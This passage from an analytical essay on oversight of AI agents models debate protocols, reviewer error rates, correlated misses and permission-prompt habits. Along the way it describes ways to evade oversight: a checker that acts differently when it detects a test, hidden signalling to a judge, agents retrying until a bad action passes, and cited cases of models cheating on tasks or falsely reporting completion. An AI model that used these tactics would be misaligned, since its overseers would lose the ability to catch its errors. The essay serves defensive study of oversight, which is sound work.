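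The sketch limits the agent to technical research questions, partly because people are expected to be less biased about those. This may be too optimistic. Irving, a co-author, later pointed out that many organisations plan to use these methods for automated safety research, and that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work." If that optimism affects the answers at the leaves, M is unsafe no matter how well the debaters play.

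### One round as a ceremony

The safety case assumes that the right messages reach the right parties, and ceremony analysis can check this. The model below is a hand-written illustration based on the opening round in Michael and colleagues' experiment, and no tool has checked it. A and B are the debaters, J is the judge, and P is a trusted platform that carries all messages over secure channels.

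| Step | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | A, B, J | n, question x and two possible answers |
| 2 | A | P | n, speech a |
| 3 | B | P | n, speech b |
| 4 | P | A, B, J | n, a, b |
| 5 | J | P | n, and either a verdict v or "continue" |

Steps 2 and 3 can happen in either order. The judge does not know which debater is honest, so the analyst should check both cases, treating the dishonest debater as part of the adversary. Three natural goals are:

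| Goal | Condition in every trace |
|---|---|
| B writes an opening speech without seeing A's (and the same with A and B exchanged) | Seen(B, a, n)@i ⇒ ∃ b, k: Submitted(B, b, n)@k ∧ k < i |
| J decides only after seeing both speeches as the debaters submitted them | Verdict(J, v, n)@k ⇒ ∃ a, b, i, j, i′, j′: Submitted(A, a, n)@i ∧ Submitted(B, b, n)@j ∧ Seen(J, a, n)@i′ ∧ Seen(J, b, n)@j′ ∧ i < i′ < k ∧ j < j′ < k |
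| J chooses the right answer | Verdict(J, v, n)@k ⇒ Correct(v, x) |

If P forwards each speech as soon as it arrives, the order of moves breaks the first goal:

`Submitted(A, a, 1), Seen(B, a, 1), Submitted(B, b, 1)`

B can now adapt an opening speech to A's, unless both speeches are held until the second arrives. Michael and colleagues had another reason to hold speeches back from the judge. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the delay could have revealed who was lying. A model that records only the order of events, and not how long they took, would miss this clue.

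The judge's script also has a weakness, because it allows a verdict after one round, before either debater can answer the other. In the experiment, judges stopped after one round in 25% of the debates they got wrong, and immediately after changing their minds in another 8%. Stopping early resembles a skip mutation, and P could prevent it by not accepting a verdict until the debaters have had another turn.

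The judge's decision also depends on what the judge sees. The experimental platform marked exact quotations from the story, so debaters could not invent evidence without the judge noticing. They could still choose quotations that gave a misleading impression, and on average the judge saw only 3.5% of the story. If the platform showed J a summary of each speech, the summaries could hide a difference between two speeches, just as a summary can hide a difference between two actions.

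Even a debate that ends with the right verdict can influence the judge in other ways, which none of the three goals above rules out. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, record every message with its sender and recipient, then look only at the messages the verifier sent or received. In their mathematical example, a debater conveys information about an unrelated matter by making small changes to reported probabilities, without losing the debate. The total amount of information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

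Saved copies of a debater need their own goals, and cross-examination works only if the copy doesn't know which branch the debate has taken. Suppose a debater said "the test passed" without specifying which test. A copy that doesn't know the branch can't pick whichever meaning helps there, so it has to commit to one or risk contradicting itself.

Cliff creates a similar problem, which Irving's post doesn't discuss. The system asks Cliff about random questions to check the rejection rate, and later asks about questions from the debate. If Cliff can tell the two apart, this run becomes possible:

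`Ask(C, y, test), Keep(C, y), Ask(C, y, live), Reject(C, y)`

Cliff rejects nothing during the check and everything during the debate, so Bob can overwrite as many answers as he likes. The system should therefore ask check questions and debate questions in the same form, and restore the same snapshot with the same random choices each time. Alice and Bob may know what Cliff will do, but no information about the debate should reach Cliff.

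All these failures concern who saw what and when, and the platform can prevent many of them. The third goal is different because the speeches, like the agent's explanation in the approval procedure, are only symbols, so J's rule allows the same verdicts for a sound argument and a clever but unsound one. If the analyst assumes an infallible judge, every verdict is correct by definition. If the judge is untrained, Tamarin immediately finds a run with a wrong verdict. Both results only restate the analyst's assumption about the judge. Irving's assumption lies between these extremes, but it concerns the fraction of questions that people get wrong, which Tamarin does not measure. The comparison guideline cannot help either, because it requires a known answer, which would make the debate unnecessary.

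## Testing the human model and estimating error rates

Tamarin can find a run in which one reviewer approves a bad action, and another in which two reviewers both approve it. It cannot measure how much rarer the second failure is, because in these models a run is either possible or impossible. A company deciding whether a second reviewer is worth the salary therefore needs an estimate of how often people make each mistake.

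### Attaching a rate to each error

Suppose the reviewer in the fresh-code design sees an action that does not fit the request. The reviewer may copy the code without comparing, with probability s, or compare and still misjudge the action, with probability j. Adding up the two bad runs gives the chance that the action gets through:

`p = s + (1 − s) × j`

If s is 15% and j is 6%, p is about 20%. These figures are invented, but they let us compare possible improvements, which Tamarin can't do. Halving the misjudgements would lower p to about 18%, while halving the skipped comparisons would lower it to about 13%, so this company should work on attention first.

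The total risk also depends on how often bad actions turn up. If one request in 500 is bad and the reviewer handles 1,000 requests, the chance that at least one bad action gets through is:

`1 − (1 − 0.002 × 0.2)^1000 ≈ 33%`

For procedures with loops and retries, an analyst can use a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM, which computes the chance of reaching a bad state. If the agent makes honest mistakes at a steady rate, every step in the model is random. If the agent is an adversary, it chooses some of the steps, and PRISM looks for the strategy with the highest chance of success.

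An agent that keeps proposing bad actions to this reviewer has an 89% chance of getting one through within ten tries. If the gateway closes the session after three refusals, the chance falls to 49%. Tamarin would report an attack in both designs. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar limit, with the automated check handing decisions back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

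People also change as they work. A model can represent this with a few states, such as alert and indifferent, and the probability that each event moves the person from one state to another. A separate model of the screen gives the probability of each button press, and multiplying the two describes the person and the screen together. An analyst can then test the same model of the person with several screens. In the simplest version, alert and indifferent people press "approve" equally often, so to be useful for oversight, the button probabilities must also depend on the person's state.

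Statistical methods can complement formal analysis, although Quamara and Viganò avoid them, partly because they may offer no definitive guarantees. The analyst can use Tamarin to find the failing runs and then estimate how likely each one is. Tamarin stops at the first attack it finds for a goal, so the estimated total error rate will be too low unless the analyst keeps looking for others.

### Human reliability analysis

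Nuclear engineers have estimated human error rates for decades. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out an influential method, THERP, in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst breaks a job into steps, looks up a basic error rate for each, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress, experience and the layout of the controls. The analyst then combines the steps in a tree of possible outcomes, including the chance that someone notices and corrects a mistake.

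A later and simpler method, SPAR-H, starts from an error rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies these rates by factors that reflect the conditions the person works under. Judging an agent's proposal is closer to diagnosis, while typing the code is an action.

Copying these numbers into a model of a software reviewer would be unwise. Control-room operators train for their tasks and rehearse emergencies, and even their error rates rest partly on expert judgement. An AI agent trained on its reviewers' decisions may also get better at producing faults they overlook, which a reactor does not. The method is still useful because it breaks the job into steps and requires analysts to consider whether one person's mistake makes another's more likely.

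### Two reviewers who miss the same things

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of bad actions, and an action goes ahead only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad actions get past both. But the rate may be higher if the reviewers rely on the same misleading summary, have the same gap in their training, or are both tired at the end of a shift.

Reliability engineers have a simple formula for this, the beta-factor formula, which they developed for backup machinery. A fraction β of each reviewer's misses comes from a shared cause that affects both, and the remaining misses are independent:

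`P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²`

If p is 20% and half of each reviewer's misses come from the shared cause, the result is 0.1 + 0.01 = 11%. The formula is approximate because it ignores that independent misses matter only when the shared cause is absent, but correcting for this changes the result by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

THERP deals with the same problem by raising the second person's error rate after the first has erred. Its formulas for low, moderate and high dependence are (1 + 19p)/20, (1 + 6p)/7 and (1 + p)/2. With p at 20%, the methods compare as follows:

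| Relation between the reviewers' misses | Second misses, given that the first did | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 4% |
| Low dependence (THERP) | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate dependence (THERP) | 31% | 6.3% |
| Half of misses shared (β = 0.5) | 55% | 11% |
| High dependence (THERP) | 60% | 12% |
| All misses shared | 100% | 20% |

In the earlier example with 1,000 requests, a second reviewer would cut the 33% risk to about 8% if the errors were independent, but only to about 20% if half were shared. A third reviewer with the same shared cause would barely help, since all three would still miss 10.1% of bad actions. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as a test run of the proposed command, would be better.

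To estimate β, the analyst must give both reviewers the same bad actions to judge, then count how many get past both. β can't be worked out by measuring each reviewer separately.

### How often people approve

AI developers have published figures on how users respond to permission requests. The simplest is the approval rate, which Anthropic reported as 93% in March 2026 and 97% a few months later. Users rejected plans much more often, 39% of the time. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to object to.

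To measure how often a reviewer approves bad requests, researchers need requests they already know are bad. The overall approval rate doesn't measure this, since even a perfect reviewer approves nearly everything when bad requests are rare.

In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the testers missed 86%. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where the agent tried to do more than its task required. When prompts showed them overreaching actions, participants approved 40.3% in the ordinary human-approval condition, 46.1% in an automatic mode, and 66.8% if they had first written their own permission policy. The comparison was exploratory and used only seven actions, but the estimates account for which of those actions each participant saw. Writing a policy might make people feel that they have already dealt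 with the risk. An analyst who measured the miss rate in one of these designs and used it for another could be badly wrong.

Many actions never reach a person. By Anthropic's August count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. About half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain shell commands without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python". In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, human review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports about agents and files, and in 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically.

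These habits can matter more than the quality of the review. If nobody sees a prompt for a quarter of bad actions, and reviewers miss 20% of the rest, then 40% of all bad actions get through, and even a perfect reviewer would let 25% through.

As users gain experience with AI agents, they seem to move from approving each step to watching and interrupting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data in which new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after about 750 sessions. Meanwhile, the share of steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%. A model that includes only approvals would miss the oversight users provide by watching and interrupting.

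### Whether a person catches what software misses

The counts from Anthropic's experiment allow a rough test of whether a person and an automated check tend to miss the same commands. The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that it allowed. By subtraction, both missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, or 10.4%. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 9.5%.

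The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the software allowed (6 of 116), compared with 15% of those it blocked (137 of 937). A chi-squared test on these counts, done by hand, gives a p-value of about 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps both missed some commands because they appeared harmless. Having the testers review the commands that the software allowed would have reduced the share of commands missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

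The software's own miss rate also depends on the test. It missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands in this experiment. In March, Anthropic had reported that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions in which a real agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automated checkers in three widely used coding agents and found that they wrongly approved 54% to 93% of actions outside the scope of the request. In one case, a checker approved an agent's proposal to delete another user's files.

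Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These sessions are closer to ordinary use than the experiment, but they were not a random sample and a model graded the harm. Users may also choose manual approval for riskier work.

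### When bad cases are rare

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. Reviewers of AI agents and auditors of flagged work face similar conditions, since nearly everything they see is fine.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused the dangerous command less often later in a session. The rarity of dangerous commands may explain part of this decline. Each tester saw only one, so those who saw it late had read more prompts and had more reason to expect that everything was safe. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this expectation from that of tiredness. Rest breaks would help with tiredness, but a rested reviewer may still expect nothing to be wrong.

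*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, hypothesizes that people review an agent's requests less closely as the number in a session grows. It also hypothesizes that people who watch the agent and interrupt it review its requests less closely. If the second hypothesis is right, an analyst should not count watching and approving as two independent safeguards.

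A company can make bad cases less rare by planting some. Airport screening systems do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A gateway could occasionally display a bad action that it will never execute, and then tell the reviewer whether they caught it. This would also measure the miss rate during ordinary work. It takes some time, and the planted actions must resemble real bad actions, or reviewers will learn to spot only the fakes.

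### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

More careful review does not always help when reviewers know less than the AI. Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. The result had looked like good evidence that people can supervise a model by questioning it.

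On a test of factual knowledge, the reanalysis suggests a less encouraging explanation. People averaged 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. They may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but it gives no protection when the model is wrong about something the person does not know. The evidence is indirect, since harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. In a second task, about long stories that people had no time to read in full, conversation length made no clear difference to accuracy.

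Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people, each of whom answered four difficult two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People using it were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they had also seen the model argue for both answers. The difference between 73% and 75% was not statistically significant.

The main study had 106 participants, all freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants:

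1. gave a probability for each of the two answers;
2. read GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was right most of the time but not always;
3. revised their probabilities;
4. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI;
5. gave their final probabilities.

Half the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research. Those participants were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right about 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all its answers. But a reviewer who accepts every answer misses every error, which is a good reason for studies to report the miss rate as well as overall accuracy.

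After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was somewhat informative. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Experts thought only 39% of the research questions suggested for its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

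It can be reasonable to become more confident after a search that finds no contradiction. But Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Bayes' rule implies that someone who correctly judges how informative a search is will, on average, lose log-odds in claims that are false. Suppose a search finds a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Finding none should raise the log-odds by `ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25`, and finding one should lower them by `ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10`. Over many wrong answers, the average change is:

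`0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 ≈ −0.15`

Participants' average went up, which suggests that they gave too much weight to the lack of a contradiction, missed the contradictions, or gave them too little weight. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. This bias could also make two reviewers miss the same errors, because both would start from the same AI answer.

The study used simple methods, two-choice questions, a model from 2023 and non-expert participants. Recchia and colleagues say it shows little about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. But they knew of no public test in which a scalable oversight method had helped human judges do better than they would by consulting a leading model that gave its best answer. Most debate experiments used an easier comparison, with advisers who were wrong half the time.

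### Mistakes that training leaves behind

The calculations so far have treated a miss rate as a fixed property of the reviewer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a reason to doubt this. It concerns a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. The paper argues that this plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

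The argument starts with tasks that have no clear test of success and that people judge with systematic errors, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a large one. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so training discourages the mistakes that reviewers catch and may reward the ones they miss. The remaining mistakes are therefore increasingly the kind that reviewers miss.

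A hand-made example shows what this does to an error rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes, of which 875 are obvious and 125 are subtle. Reviewers miss 10% of the obvious ones and 90% of the subtle ones, which is 200 mistakes, or 20% overall. Now suppose that each round of training removes exactly the mistakes that reviewers caught:

| | Mistakes made | Mistakes missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
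| Before training | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| After one round | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| After two rounds | 110 | 92 | 84% |

The reviewers have not changed, and the agent has improved, since fewer of its mistakes now get through. But a company still using the original 20% miss rate would expect 22 of the remaining 110 mistakes to get through, when 92 do. Real training may also remove mistakes that nobody caught or create new ones. Still, any miss rate measured on one agent's mistakes may be wrong for its successor.

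The paper describes other ways an AI's mistakes may be harder to catch than a person's. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this. Agents can also produce far more work than people can review carefully, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

Reviewers' mistakes may also be related, because copies of one agent share the same training and human reviewers share biases. For example, ten papers might all support the claim that a new model is safe, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If half of each paper's risk comes from an assumption they all share, the beta-factor formula puts that chance at 10%.

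The argument is mostly a forecast. The paper cites tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and, in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. It also notes that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch. Nobody seems to have measured how a reviewer's miss rate changes over several rounds of training, although a company that keeps old versions of its agent could measure this.

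### Trying the model on people

An analyst can test a model of a reviewer by writing down what it predicts and then watching people use the procedure. The predictions should state which errors people might make, roughly how often, and which errors the model rules out. For the fresh-code design, the model includes the possibility that a reviewer copies the code without comparing or types the code from the wrong window. Under the comparison guideline, it also predicts that reviewers will never approve an action they have read if it does not fit the request.

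The test needs bad actions that the researchers understand but the participants do not know about in advance. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests tasks that experts can judge but other people find difficult, and finished research that is too recent for the AI to have seen. It also proposes that one team get an agent to hide errors in research papers while another team tries to find them. Errors chosen to get past reviewers should give a more realistic miss rate than random mistakes would.

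Experiments should record whether people who refuse a command have found what is wrong with it, as well as whether they approve or refuse. Someone who refuses a command because it looks unfamiliar may not catch a bad one that looks familiar. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies do not check whether judges who reject a flawed answer have found the actual flaw. They provide questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with the errors marked or described so that researchers can check this.

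Measuring rare errors requires large tests. If nobody makes a certain error in 300 trials, the analyst can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 1%. Estimating how often reviewers miss the same bad action takes a similar number of trials. If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad actions, a test with about 300 bad actions would clearly distinguish a joint miss rate of 4% from one of 11%, but a test with 100 might not. If only one action in 100 is bad, as it might be in ordinary work, collecting 300 bad actions would take about 30,000 requests. Anthropic kept its bad cases rare by recruiting many people and showing each person only one bad case. Researchers could do the same with pairs of reviewers.

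The results may call for different changes to the model:

| What the test finds | What the analyst should do |
|---|---|
| A predicted error at about the expected rate | Keep that part of the model |
| A predicted error at a different rate | Change the rate and recalculate the risk |
| A predicted error that nobody makes | Lower the rate, but keep the error as a possibility |
| An error that the model excludes | Change the person's role script or guidelines, then check every goal again |

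The last result is the most serious, because a proof about the old model no longer covers what people do. The permission rules that users write are an example. In the approval procedure, H can only read a request and answer it, but real users also tell the software to stop asking. Once the analyst adds this step, a check by hand immediately finds a new failing run:

`Asked(r), Allowed(H, python), Executed(m′, 1)`

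H has allowed all Python commands, and the agent uses one to carry out m′, which does not fit the request. Agreement, intent and single use all fail, even if H compares every action that appears on the screen, because m′ never appears there. The designer could remove the option to allow whole classes of commands, limit it to commands that can do little harm, or send the allowed commands to an automated check. Anthropic chose the last option for its automatic mode, which ignores rules that would let an agent run arbitrary code.

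The analyst should then test the revised model on new people and new bad actions, since a model adjusted to fit one group's mistakes will describe that group well. The analyst should also test again when the agent is updated, even if the reviewers and the screen stay the same, because the new version may make different mistakes.
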